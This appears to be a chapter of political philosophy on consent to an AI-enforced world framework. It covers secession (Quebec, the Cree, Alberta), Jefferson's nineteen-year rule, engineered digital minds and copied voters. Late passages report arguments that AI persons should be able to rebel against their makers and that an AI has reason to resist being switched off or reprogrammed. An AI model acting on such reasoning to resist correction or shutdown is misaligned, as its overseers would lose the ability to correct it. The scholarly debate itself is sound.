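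Letting people leave would make the settlement less secure than kh's version, a galaxy too far away for anyone to leave. Distance would protect the inhabitants from the rest of the universe without depending on anyone's goodwill. An enclave that people could leave would have to be within reach, so an AI or its makers would have to guard the entrance and could one day let others in. Adults who know what they are giving up could reasonably choose either greater safety from outsiders or the ability to leave. The ability to leave matters more for children, because without it they would be bound by a choice they never made.

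Even if everybody could move to a separate world without AI, staying would not show tacit consent to a worldwide framework. The enforcer would have final authority in both places, so a person could choose how closely to live with AI, but neither choice would show that she accepts the enforcer's rule. Leaving would also be harder for her than for Hume's peasant, who had to give up only his country and his language, because she would lose most of the people she knows and the medicine that might keep her alive.

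## Quebec: when part of a state may leave

Settlers in an AI-free galaxy would have to give up their homes. Secession, in which a region breaks away from its state, lets people change their government without moving. Quebec, Canada's mainly French-speaking province, came close to seceding on 30 October 1995, when voters rejected sovereignty by 50.58 to 49.42 per cent, a margin of about 54,000 votes out of 4.7 million.

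### A province that never signed

Quebec was already a holdout of a kind. In 1982 Britain gave Canada the power to amend its own constitution, and Canada added a charter of rights. Nine provinces agreed to the changes. Quebec's government refused, partly because the charter limited its control over who could attend English schools, but the changes bound Quebec anyway. Canada's leaders thus went further than the American founders, who had let nine states go ahead without Rhode Island but had not bound it to the new rules.

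This was a mild form of forced inclusion, because Quebec had belonged to Canada since 1867 and kept its seats in Parliament. Later governments still tried to win its signature. An agreement to recognise Quebec as a "distinct society" lapsed in 1990 because two provinces had not ratified it in time, and support for independence jumped. Voters across Canada rejected a broader package in 1992.

In the 1995 referendum, Quebecers voted on whether Quebec should become sovereign after formally offering Canada an economic and political partnership. In polls, a sizeable minority of Yes voters said they expected Quebec to remain part of Canada, so a narrow Yes victory would have been poor evidence that most Quebecers wanted a separate country.

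### A duty to negotiate

The federal government asked the Supreme Court of Canada whether Quebec could leave on its own authority. In *Reference re Secession of Quebec* (1998), the court unanimously answered that Quebec could not. Because the text does not mention secession, the court reasoned from the constitution's underlying principles of democracy, federalism, the rule of law and the protection of minorities. A Quebec vote to leave could not by itself override the rights of everyone else in the federation, but the other provinces could not ignore such a vote either.

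If a clear majority voted to leave in answer to a clear question, both sides would have to negotiate in good faith. Quebec could not dictate the terms. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Reference re Secession of Quebec* explains that Quebec could, however, start a process leading to independence in which Canada had to take part. The judges left it to politicians to decide what counted as clear, and did not say what would happen if the talks failed.

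Parliament filled part of the gap with the Clarity Act of 2000. Before a referendum, the House of Commons decides whether the question is clear, and it must reject one that mixes independence with a new partnership, as the 1995 question did. After the vote, under section 2 as published by Justice Canada, the House decides whether a clear majority has shown a clear will to leave. Quebec responded with its own law, under which half the valid votes plus one is enough.

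The Clarity Act lets one side of the dispute decide whether the other side's majority was big enough. A threshold fixed in advance is fairer because the losers can't complain that it was changed. The European Union insisted on 55 per cent before Montenegro voted on leaving its union with Serbia in 2006, and 55.5 per cent voted to leave. The constitution of Saint Kitts and Nevis requires two-thirds, so Nevis stayed in 1998 although 62 per cent of its voters chose to leave.

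### The Cree and Inuit votes

Six days before the referendum, the Cree of northern Quebec held their own on whether they consented to Quebec separating them and their land from Canada. According to Parliament Audit's *When Quebec Tried to Leave Canada, the Crees Voted First* (2026), 96.3 per cent chose to remain in Canada, and the Inuit of Quebec's far north voted much the same way. The two peoples numbered only about 20,000. But the territory covered by their 1975 agreement with Quebec and Canada makes up about two-thirds of the province and includes some of its largest hydroelectric dams.

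The Cree can argue that if 51 per cent of Quebecers may take Quebec out of Canada, 96 per cent of Cree may keep their land in it. Providence similarly prepared in 1790 to join the union without the rest of Rhode Island. Separatists relied on five international lawyers who advised in 1992 that an independent Quebec would keep its provincial borders. Keeping existing borders helps prevent border wars, but it is a weak answer to the Cree, because Canada's Parliament extended Quebec over their land in 1898 and 1912 without asking them. In 1998, Canada's Supreme Court said that negotiators would have to consider Aboriginal interests, but it did not decide whether the Cree could stay.

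The result of a vote depends heavily on who is allowed to vote. Independence nearly won in Quebec, lost overwhelmingly among the Cree, and would surely have lost in Canada as a whole. Another vote could not settle which electorate was right, because someone would first have to decide who could vote in it.

### Alberta's treaties

First Nations (Indigenous peoples) in Alberta, an oil-rich province in western Canada, have recently argued against independence on grounds that do not depend on how many people vote for it. In July 2025 the separatist Mitch Sylvestre applied to start a petition for a referendum on independence. In December Justice Colin Feasby ruled that independence would violate Canada's charter of rights and the treaties First Nations had signed with the Crown.

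OKT Law (2025), which represented the Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation in the case, explains Feasby's reasoning about the treaties. Canada had made its main promises before Alberta existed, and an independent Alberta could not simply take Canada's place. Feasby concluded that contract law, international law and Cree law all require one party's consent before the other party to a treaty can be replaced. A new international border would also obstruct movement through lands where a treaty had promised people free travel.

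The day before the ruling, Alberta's government had introduced a law removing the requirement that petitions conform to the constitution. Sylvestre applied again the day it took effect. In May 2026 Justice Shaina Leonard quashed the new petition, partly because the province had not consulted the First Nations. Bankes (2026), in *When is a Citizen Initiative Petition a Dead Parrot?*, explains why the judge required consultation so early. Once a petition had enough signatures, the law obliged the government to hold a referendum and carry out the result, so consultation after the vote would have been too late.

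Premier Danielle Smith opposes independence, but she called a vote for 19 October on whether to begin the legal process towards a binding referendum. ABC News' *Alberta voters reject a move toward independence in referendum backing Canadian unity* (2026) reports that separatists in her own party had pressured her. First Nations organisers now had to worry about tacit consent, because someone who rejects the province's authority over the question may not want to vote, but others may take her absence for agreement. Calgary Journal's *‘Silence could be consent’* (2026) describes their drive to get out the vote, joined by Angel Houle, who had never voted in a provincial election. The Cree had avoided the problem of tacit consent in 1995 by holding their own vote.

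In the official count, 74.9 per cent voted to stay in Canada and 25.1 per cent to begin the process (Lavallee-Koenig, 2026, *Alberta referendum official results*). Early results showed that First Nations communities overwhelmingly supported staying (Cournoyer, 2026, *Albertans overwhelmingly vote to stay in Canada*). Smith promised not to call another separation vote while she is premier, but she is still appealing against Leonard's ruling. She argues that a petition only asks the government to consider a policy, and that nobody will collect 177,000 signatures if a court can throw them out (Hunt, 2026, *‘We think there were errors made in law’*). She has a point about the wasted effort. But Leonard's reasoning depends on the government having to act on the result. A law that left the government free to refuse could allow consultation to wait until after the signatures were collected.

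Feasby did not decide whether First Nations have a veto over independence. A veto would let a small part of the population block everyone else, as Rhode Island once could. But the treaties cover nearly the whole province, so First Nations could not keep them intact by staying in Canada with a small piece of land. The sounder principle is that a region may leave a union but may not take the union's place in its agreements with others. An independent Alberta would have to negotiate new treaties with First Nations, which would give them something close to a veto, but one based on promises Canada had already made to them.

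### Leaving as a remedy for injustice

Philosophers disagree about whether Quebec needed a grievance to leave. Allen Buchanan argues in *Justice, Legitimacy, and Self-Determination* (2004) that a group may secede unilaterally only to escape serious injustice, by which he means large-scale violations of human rights, unjust annexation, or a state's persistent breach of an agreement on self-government. Quebec would have failed this test in 1995. It had a real complaint about the 1982 constitution, but Quebecers had full political rights and had held the office of prime minister for about 35 of the previous 50 years. Buchanan does not object to a secession that both sides accept.

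His case rests largely on incentives. If any region could leave at will, a rich region could threaten to leave whenever it lost a vote, just as a strategic holdout threatens not to join. Central governments would also stop giving regions control of schools, police and taxes, because each new power would make leaving easier.

Critics reply that a people should not have to prove oppression to secede, just as a spouse should not have to prove cruelty to divorce. In 1905 Norwegians voted by 368,208 to 184 to end their union with Sweden, which had not seriously oppressed them. Sweden agreed to let them go, so Buchanan can accept the outcome. But his theory implies that Sweden had the right to refuse, and it is hard to see what would have justified a refusal when almost every voter wanted to leave.

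### A right for any group that can govern itself

Christopher Heath Wellman argues in *A Theory of Secession* (2005) that a state may coerce people who never agreed to it because, without a state, they would be in danger from one another. This justifies only the coercion needed to protect them. If a region could keep the peace and protect rights by itself, and the rest of the country could still do so without it, the state may not hold the region against the will of its majority. Quebec had seven million people, more than Denmark, and Canada could have survived with a gap between Ontario and the Atlantic provinces. By this reasoning, had a majority voted Yes, Quebec would have had the right to leave.

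The philosopher Harry Beran reached a similar conclusion in *A Liberal Theory of Secession* (1984) by starting from consent. He thought a region's majority should be free to withdraw its consent and leave with its territory, as long as it gave groups inside the region the same right. Beran's theory would have allowed Quebec to leave if it had let the Cree leave too, which separatist leaders refused to do.

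The usual objection is that this process would never stop, since a town could leave the region and a street could leave the town. Beran therefore excluded some groups, including those too small to take on a state's duties. That limit would not have excluded the Cree, who wanted to stay in Canada and so did not need to run a state.

A harder problem is that smaller units still contain people who lose the vote. English speakers in Montreal lived on the same streets as separatists. In Alberta's rural district of Drayton Valley–Devon, 45.2 per cent voted to begin the process of leaving, a far larger share than in the province as a whole but still a minority. Redrawing borders can reduce the number of people living under a government they voted against, but not to zero.

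### A right of nations

In *National Self-Determination* (1990), Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz give the right to self-determination to groups whose common culture shapes most of their members' lives. They argue that people's self-respect depends partly on how such a group is faring, and that the group is usually the best judge of whether it needs its own state. French-speaking Quebecers plausibly qualify. But because secession is so hard to undo, Margalit and Raz require an overwhelming and lasting majority, and only about 60 per cent of French speakers voted Yes in the 1995 referendum.

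David Miller, who also defends national self-determination, thinks that most Quebecers, Scots and Catalans belong to a smaller nation inside a larger one, so self-government within the larger state may suit them better than independence. A separatist who feels no attachment to Canada can answer that this description doesn't fit them.

Critics of the national theory point out that the world has far more potential nations than it has room for states. The Cree and Inuit are nations too, and their majorities were much clearer than Quebec's. Their claim is also at least as strong as Quebec's under the other theories. Beran's theory would require Quebec to grant them the right it claimed for itself. On Buchanan's test they had the more serious grievance, because Quebec began building dams on Cree hunting grounds in 1971 without first reaching an agreement with them.

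### From an indestructible union to exit at will

After the American Civil War, the new government of Texas wanted to recover bonds that its Confederate predecessor had sold. It could sue directly in the US Supreme Court only if Texas was a state. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the Court held that Texas had never stopped being a state, because the Constitution had created "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States". Chief Justice Salmon Chase relied partly on the Articles of Confederation, which had called the union perpetual. The Articles are an awkward authority for this, since eleven states had abandoned them in 1789 without waiting for the other two.

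Chase did allow a state to leave by revolution or with the consent of the other states. His rule is therefore closer to Canada's than it sounds, but the other American states have no duty even to discuss secession.

Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union lets a member leave for any reason. Membership ends two years after the member gives notice, unless it agrees a different date with the others. Britain voted to leave in 2016, with 51.9 per cent in favour, and left in January 2020 after three extensions. Scotland left with it, although 62 per cent of its voters had chosen to remain.

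Britain's exit partly bears out Buchanan's fear of threats, because Prime Minister David Cameron used the approaching referendum to win concessions from the other members. But the deadline in Article 50 also puts pressure on a country that leaves without a deal, and no other member has followed Britain out. Easy exit suits a union of states better than it suits a single state. Britain already had its own courts, army and currency, while a region of a state usually has to build some of these or divide them. (The nuclear treaty and the draft ban on superintelligence also have exit clauses.)

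International law neither forbids secession in general nor clearly grants a right to it outside colonies and occupied territories. When Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008, the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the declaration was lawful. The Court advised in 2010, by ten votes to four, that the declaration broke no rule of international law. The Court did not decide whether Kosovo had a right to leave or had become a state. In practice, a region that declares independence succeeds if it keeps control of its territory and enough other states recognise it. The Canadian judges thought that foreign governments might consider whether Quebec had negotiated in good faith when deciding on recognition.

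### When nobody can leave the enforcer

Under the two-rule framework, Quebec could leave Canada but would still be bound by the bans on building a superintelligence and attacking a neighbour. Buchanan's remedy of secession would work against an oppressive state, especially if the enforcer kept that state's army out. It would not help against an abusive enforcer. The enforcer's victims would need a court with power over it or a way to replace it.

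The framework's founders can draw their best argument for refusing exit from Wellman's theory. He lets a group leave only if people would still be protected afterward, and one territory free to build a superintelligence might end the ban's protection for everyone. But the founders must make this case separately for each rule. They could not use it to keep a country under a common tax or school system, because those can continue after a member leaves.

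Beran's argument can still help to justify the states under the framework, since people could withdraw from them, but not the enforcer, from which nobody could withdraw. The framework conflicts least with the national theory, because most nations want control over their language, schools and land, and a framework that leaves those matters open has no reason to deny them that control.

A people that leaves a state could also get its own share of what AI produces, so the way shares are assigned affects the incentive to leave. Suppose 100 member states divide the gains equally, so each gets 1 per cent. If one of them splits in two, its halves together get 2/101, or almost 2 per cent, and every other state has a reason to split as well. Giving each state an equal vote creates the same incentive. If the shares belong to individuals, a region of a million people takes a million shares with it,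 and leaving by itself gains it nothing. Oil and other natural resources would remain a problem, because a region rich in them could still leave poorer regions behind.

The Canadian duty to negotiate could help a dissatisfied people even if they could not leave the framework. If a clear majority in a territory voted against one of the framework's rules, the other members would have to discuss changing it. In Canada the duty has some force because Quebec could eventually declare independence and seek recognition abroad. Under a worldwide framework, there would be no foreign governments to recognise a breakaway territory, so the other members could refuse to negotiate without consequence. An independent court would therefore need the power to impose a settlement. The settlement would still fail if an AI were enforcing a text that nobody could amend.

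### Why a minimal framework could allow more secession than a state

States resist secession because they would lose taxpayers, ports and army bases. A framework with only two rules loses none of these when a member divides, since both rules still apply to both halves. Its enforcer could let Quebec leave Canada, the Cree leave Quebec and a single village leave the Cree. An enforcer that reliably stopped attacks would remove most of the danger many people fear from endless division, which is that small states are weak and neighbours fight over borders. A village on its own would still run a poor hospital, but it could share one with its neighbours.

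Secession can also leave a new minority in the power of a new majority, and neither of the two rules prevents that. The founders could add a bill of rights, but the enforcer would then have to supervise how every community treats its members, which is the kind of power Kukathas feared. They could instead adopt Beran's condition and recognise a new state only if it offers its own minorities the same right to leave. This would protect the Cree much better than it would protect a minority scattered through a city.

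To enforce the ban on attacking a neighbour, the enforcer also has to know who counts as a neighbour. If Quebec declared independence and Canadian police stayed in Montreal, they would be either enforcing the law at home or occupying another country. The same question would arise if Quebec's police then entered Cree land. An AI with orders to stop invasions would have to decide whether the police were invaders in each case, and so would decide which secessions succeed.

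The founders therefore need a rule on secession even if they would rather leave it open. They could borrow Canada's requirements, a clear referendum question and a duty to negotiate, but set the required majority in advance and have someone other than the state that would lose territory judge the vote. While talks continued, the enforcer could stop both sides from using force to change who controls the disputed land. That would favour whoever already held it, so the talks would need a deadline.

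## Jefferson's nineteen years: people born or created after the founding

Every Quebecer now under 49 was too young to vote in the 1995 independence referendum or not yet born. Any lasting constitution will likewise bind people who had no part in making it. Thomas Jefferson thought its makers had no right to bind them. On 6 September 1789, while Rhode Island was still refusing to ratify the US Constitution, he wrote to James Madison that every constitution naturally expires after nineteen years. A framework enforced by AI makes his problem harder, because its founders might never die and people might build new minds that approve of it from the start.

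### The earth belongs to the living

In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, Jefferson takes it as self-evident that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces but do not own it. When a man dies, his land goes back to society, and his son or creditor may receive it only under the law of the living. If he could, by his own right, burden the land with debts that outlast him, he could spend the income of several generations in advance, and the land would belong to the dead.

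Jefferson applies the same reasoning to whole generations. A son who inherits land has to pay his father's debts because the law of their society requires it, but no such law applies between two successive generations. If earlier French kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest took the entire rent of France, the French of 1789 would not have to hand over their country, because their right to the soil came from nature, not from their kings.

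Jefferson applied the same reasoning to constitutions. He thought the living may govern themselves as they please, but their laws lose authority when they die, and enforcing a constitution for longer is "an act of force, and not of right". Much of this was commonplace at the time, as Sloan (1993) points out in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*. Jefferson went further by calculating when a generation's laws would expire.

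### How Jefferson reached nineteen years

Jefferson counted people as adults from 21 and expected them to live another 34 years on average. In a hypothetical village of 34 adults, one of each age from 21 to 54, the oldest dies every year and one young person turns 21. After 17 years, 17 of the original adults are left, alongside 17 newcomers. From the next year on, the people who agreed to the village's rules are a minority.

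Real people die at scattered ages, so Jefferson used a table by the French naturalist Buffon that listed the ages at 23,994 deaths. He imagined a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at those ages. He states only his results, but anyone with the table can reach them in four steps:

1. Add up the people alive at every age. The population is always 617,703.
2. Count those over 21. There are 348,417 adults, and half of that is about 174,200.
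3. After *t* years, the original adults who survive are exactly the people aged 21 + *t* or more. Count down from the oldest until the total reaches 174,200, which happens at an age of 39 years and 8 months.
4. Subtract 21. Half the original adults are dead after 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounds to 19 years.

Jefferson expected the objection that a constitution needs no expiry date if people can repeal it. He answered that repeal is much harder than it looks, because the people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and factions and bribes corrupt their councils. An expiry date would end a bad law even if nobody managed to repeal it, unless enough people still wanted it. This argument is even stronger against a locked-in framework, which might not allow repeal at all.

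But the nineteen-year rule protects only majorities. A woman who turns 21 the day after the founding must wait nearly nineteen years for a say, and by the end of the term almost half of adults have never had one.

### Madison's reply

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790, that the idea was a great one but did not fit the course of human affairs. He argued that a government remade so often would lose the respect that comes with age. Each revision would create factions that might not otherwise exist, and if the public failed to agree in time, there would be no government. Letting ordinary laws expire would cause similar trouble, because most property rights depend on them. Property would lose value as the deadline approached, and those who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones.

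Madison also argued that the living owe something for the earth they inherit, because nature gave them only the bare land and the dead made the improvements. A debt taken on to repel a conquest benefits people not yet born, who would otherwise grow up conquered, so he thought it fair that they help repay it. His test was that the dead must not leave the living more debt than benefit.

A ban on superintelligence passes this test easily if the danger is real, because later generations survive in return for giving up one technology. A clause that reserved most of the resources of space for the founders' heirs would fail it. The test therefore supports a minimal framework better than an ambitious one. But someone has to weigh what later generations gain against what they give up, and if the founders do it, they will probably overvalue what they gave.

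Madison's last argument concerned majority rule. Jefferson assumed that a majority may bind everyone else for nineteen years. Madison thought this power came from an agreement that, in strict theory, everyone must have accepted. People who come of age later were not there to accept it. Unless their assent can be tacit, each time somebody turned 21 everyone would have to approve every law again, or at least the new member would have to expressly accept majority rule. He concluded that society may infer assent "where no positive dissent appears".

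This works for people who have never thought about the matter, but it doesn't bind a young woman who says no on her twenty-first birthday, because her dissent is explicit.

### Locke's children and Hume's silkworms

Locke had already denied that parents can consent for their children. In the *Second Treatise*, a child is born a subject of no country or government, and on reaching the age of discretion may choose which to join. Locke thought most people did make this choice, but that it went unnoticed because they made it one at a time, as they inherited land. Land came with the condition that its owner obey the local government, so a son who took his father's farm also took on his father's allegiance.

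Jefferson's principle undermines Locke's answer. If the living hold the earth by nature, the dead cannot attach conditions to it. Locke's answer also never covered children who inherited nothing.

Hume thought this approach rested on a false picture of generations. If one generation died all at once and another replaced it, as with silkworms, each could choose its own government. But because human generations overlap, he argued, the young must mostly conform to the constitution they find. Jefferson began with the same imaginary case, a generation whose members are all born on one day and all die on another, but concluded that overlap changed only the length of the term. Hume is right that overlap makes a clean start impractical, but it doesn't follow that the young have agreed to anything.

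His comparison with the sleeping man carried aboard a ship applies even more strongly to people born later, since a child born at sea never boarded. A digital mind, meaning one that runs on a computer, would be in a worse position still, because whoever owns the computer decides whether it runs. It could not jump overboard or even stay on deck without permission, so its continued existence under a framework would show only that nobody had switched it off.

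### When founders do not die, or new minds multiply

In Jefferson's society, the number of adults never changes, so the surviving founders become a minority of adults at the same moment that most founders have died. The two events no longer coincide if people stop dying or the population grows.

Jefferson's 348,417 adults live another 34 years on average, so about 10,250 people must come of age each year to replace those who die. Suppose medicine then ends death from ageing and disease. If people keep coming of age at that rate and nobody dies, newcomers outnumber the founders after 34 years. If only the founders get the medicine, newcomers die and are replaced as before, so their number levels off at 348,417 and the founders never become a minority.

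Created minds could change the balance much faster. Suppose eight billion people agree to a framework when there are a million digital minds, none of which has a vote. If the number of digital minds doubles every year, it passes eight billion in the thirteenth year. If the founders are digital minds and their population doubles every year, the founders make up half of it after one year.

| Assumption | Most founders dead | Founders a minority |
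|---|---|---|
| Jefferson's society | After 19 years | After 19 years |
| Nobody dies | Never | After 34 years |
| Founders live forever, later people die | Never | Never |
| Eight billion undying founders, a million digital minds doubling yearly | Never | After 13 years |
| Founders are digital minds, doubling yearly | Never | After 1 year |

Under Jefferson's rule, a framework lasts until its founders die, so a generation that never died could govern forever. Ending the framework once its founders became a minority would fit his purpose better, but whoever created new minds could then decide when it ended.

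Calendar years may also be the wrong measure. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human brains. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a human brain, a nineteen-year term would feel like 19,000 years.

### Minds designed to approve

No one knows which AI systems, if any, will be persons. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), published by Google DeepMind, warns that disagreement about which ones are conscious could be deep and hard to resolve. If some are persons, their makers will be able to choose much of what these systems want. The founders of the two-rule framework might build a million minds that sincerely approve of both rules and can give good reasons for them.

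The philosopher Stephen Petersen gives grounds for counting their approval. His paper *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007) defends designing robots that want to serve human ends, even if they are as intelligent as people. He later argued that designing such robots is not wrong if they enjoy their work and their desires would survive careful reflection. A mind that still approved of the framework after careful reflection would seem to have agreed to it as much as a human brought up to approve of it.

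Shulman and Bostrom add that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. A person whose parents had engineered her desires might have other, underlying wishes that conflict with them, but a digital mind could have none. They also suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to preserve protections for humans.

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza reply that it matters how a mind came by its values. They imagine two conscious space probes that dive into the Sun to collect data. Sun Probe's makers built it to want this, and it sets off as soon as it begins to think. Second Probe grows up among robot parents and teachers, tries out other values and slowly decides to become a solar scientist. By the time they dive, the two may be identical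 apart from their memories, and both feel free. But only Second Probe had a chance to want something else, so its choice is more fully its own. Schwitzgebel and Garza therefore propose that any AI with a human-like ability to reflect on its values should get time to explore and perhaps reject them.

*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about AI servants who are happy and free to quit. It borrows the case of a dean who hypnotises a relaxed scholar into becoming as industrious as her colleague. The two women now have the same desires, but only the colleague governs herself. Bales thinks a mind is less autonomous when it has its desires because they suit its maker. Other outside influences need not have this effect, or no human would be free. The right to quit gives little protection to someone whose maker has removed the wish to leave.

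Parents and schools also teach children to value their country's constitution, often because this is useful to the country. The difference is that this teaching sometimes fails, so a framework's founders could cite new minds' agreement much more confidently if some of those minds refused.

Part of the disagreement comes from conflating two uses of consent. Consent is evidence that an arrangement suits a person, and it gives others permission to go ahead. Engineered approval is worthless as evidence. Suppose people who are free to refuse approve of a good framework 80 per cent of the time and a bad one 20 per cent of the time. One person's approval then multiplies the odds that the framework is good by four. Approval from a mind designed to approve of either kind does not change the odds, but an objection from such a mind would be very strong evidence that something had gone wrong.

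Whether engineered approval gives permission is less clear. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if it can consent, but that such consent does not reliably protect an AI if someone engineered it. They would also avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would be glad to exist. A refusal is then enough to stop something even though approval is not enough to justify it, and this seems right for frameworks too.

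The AI that enforces the framework may itself be a mind of this kind. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, argues that an AI person with proper self-respect would put its own interests first when that was reasonable, and would rebel if its makers oppressed it badly enough. In his book draft *Humanlike* (2026), he says designers should give such persons the ability and the inclination to rebel if mistreated. Few people would want an enforcer like that in charge of the world's armies, but on his view a conscious enforcer that could never question its orders would be a happy slave.

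Schwitzgebel thinks designers can avoid breaking the rule by building a system that lacks whatever makes someone a person, if they can tell whether it does. He also allows that the rule could be set aside if a single obedient superintelligence were the only way to save humanity. That exception might cover the AI that enforces the framework, but it would not cover a million obedient voters.

### Majorities made of copies

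Copying a mind is much quicker than raising a child. In Jefferson's society, anyone with enough computers could make 348,418 copies of a loyal mind and outvote all the existing adults combined. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any chosen cause, a democracy must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

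Similar limits would probably seem fair if humans could multiply this way. Shulman and Bostrom imagine a machine that turns garden waste into a baby every few minutes, and expect that societies would soon restrict its use. They suggest that someone who copies herself might have to share her vote with the copies. If she made 999 copies, each of the thousand would have a thousandth of a vote, so copying would gain her no extra voting power.

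Dividing one vote among a thousand copies of a person is fair on the day they are made, when they all think alike. After twenty years in different jobs and with different friends, they may disagree about everything. Each is then a separate person who has a thousandth of her neighbour's vote because of how she was created, which looks rather like the hereditary rank that Kant rejected. A fairer rule would let a copy's share grow with the years she had lived apart. Copies might also merge again, which *Different Strokes for Different Folks...er, Persons* gives as a reason not to extend human citizenship unchanged to artificial persons.

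Some writers would give created minds legal rights but no vote. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. Under present law, a company can switch off or reprogram an AI whose goals differ from its own. The AI has reason to resist and the company has reason to act first, so each does best by disabling the other, though both would gain from peace. Trade gives the AI a reason not to attack, because it would lose the years of profitable deals it expects to make with humans. Salib and Goldstein think political rights are probably superfluous. *Personhood for digital minds is good* also leaves out the vote for now, since nobody has a defence against one person voting through many copies.

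These are good arguments about how to keep the peace, as they were meant to be, but they do not show that created minds have agreed to the framework. A mind with a bank account and no vote is in much the same position as a foreign resident who pays taxes, except that it has no other country where it can vote.

### Complaining about the rules that made one exist

Suppose a woman named Lucy, born a century after the founding, complains that the framework gives her too small a share of what AI produces. The founders' defenders could answer that she owes the framework her life. It affected where people worked and whom they met, and if her parents had met a year later, they would have had a different child. Under fairer rules, someone else would have been born instead and been better off than Lucy is. If Lucy's life is worth living, the founders do not seem to have harmed her.

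Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and its best-known statement is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit thought a choice can be worse even if it is worse for nobody, because the people who live as a result have worse lives than others would have had. That explains why the founders should have chosen better, but it does not give Lucy a complaint of her own.

Schwitzgebel imagines two parents who have a child only on the understanding that they will give it a happy life until the age of nine and then kill it painlessly, so they can spend the money on other things. The child would not have existed on any other terms and might prefer nine good years to none, yet the parents do wrong, and the child plainly has a claim against them. Nozick likewise wrote that an existing person has claims even against people who created him in order to violate those claims.

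Lucy also has a simpler reply. She objects to what the enforcer will do tomorrow, and changing the rules then would not undo her birth, which depended on what the founders did a hundred years ago. The non-identity problem may protect the founders from blame, but it gives no reason to keep enforcing their rules.

A digital mind can make the same reply to a maker who created it only because it would approve of the framework. The maker might say that nobody will create more minds if existing ones can stop approving. That may be true, but only the existing mind has a complaint, because minds that are never created cannot have one. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that creating AIs does not appreciably weaken people's obligations to them, and probably gives the makers extra duties like those parents have to their children.

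### What each remedy would cost

An expiry date gives later people the most power, because they need only do nothing for the framework to end. For a ban on superintelligence, it is also the most dangerous option. If each renewal had a 95 per cent chance of succeeding, the ban would have only a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten renewals, or 190 years. Someone could also prepare in secret for the first day without a ban. The founders could keep the old rules in force until new ones replaced them, but anyone who liked the old rules would then have a reason to block agreement, which is the problem Jefferson saw with relying on repeal. Members can also give up an expiry date permanently, as the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995 when they agreed to extend it indefinitely.

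It would be better for the enforcer's mandate to expire than the ban. Every nineteen years, say, the living would have to choose who or what enforced the rules. If they could not agree, the old enforcer would continue for a short fixed period. This would let them dismiss an abusive enforcer without permitting anyone to build a superintelligence. Enforcement would still be weaker during the handover, and an enforcer strong enough to hold the world to a rule might be able to refuse to leave.

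Periodic conventions keep the rules in force while people reconsider them. Jefferson moved towards this in 1816, when he recommended that Virginia provide for revising its constitution every nineteen or twenty years. Under New York's constitution, voters decide every twenty years whether to hold a convention, and in 2017 they declined. That refusal is some evidence of agreement, because they could have said yes. But a convention with unlimited powers risks lifting the ban by a narrow vote, perhaps with the help of newly created voters. Requiring a large majority to lift it would reduce this risk, but then a growing number of later people would live under a rule that most of them opposed.

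A right to refuse at adulthood follows Locke most closely, but it would have to be partial. About 130 million people come of age each year, and if one in a thousand could opt out of the ban, another 130,000 people a year would be free to build a superintelligence. New adults could therefore refuse membership, with its vote and benefits, but not the ban. Their refusal would at least be on record, so the enforcer could not count them as having consented.

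A digital mind couldn't safely use this right if its owner could delete it for saying no, so it would need a guaranteed supply of computing power. But such guarantees become unsustainable when minds can copy themselves. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds multiplied fast enough, an equal income for everyone would have to fall below what a human needs to live. Schwitzgebel and Garza also want such minds to have time to explore other values. They accept that an AI free to change its values would be less useful and more dangerous than one whose values its makers could fix, and say it might be wise never to create an AI with that freedom.

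Limits on creating voters protect the ban from manufactured majorities, but enforcing them requires inspecting private computers, since a person could make a million minds in a basement. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector that reports any crime and then forgets everything else it saw. A more serious problem is that strict limits could keep power with the founders. If they did not die and admitted no new voters, they would remain the majority for as long as the framework lasted.

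The founders could limit how many new voters they admit each year instead of limiting the total. In Jefferson's society, the people who came of age each year amounted to about 3 per cent of adults. If a framework admitted new voters, whether born or built, at 3 per cent of the founders' number each year, newcomers would outnumber undying founders after about 34 years. That pace would stop anyone from manufacturing a majority quickly but still give later people control eventually. Someone other than the founders would have to choose which created minds to admit, because the founders could otherwise admit only those that approved of the framework and never lose a vote.
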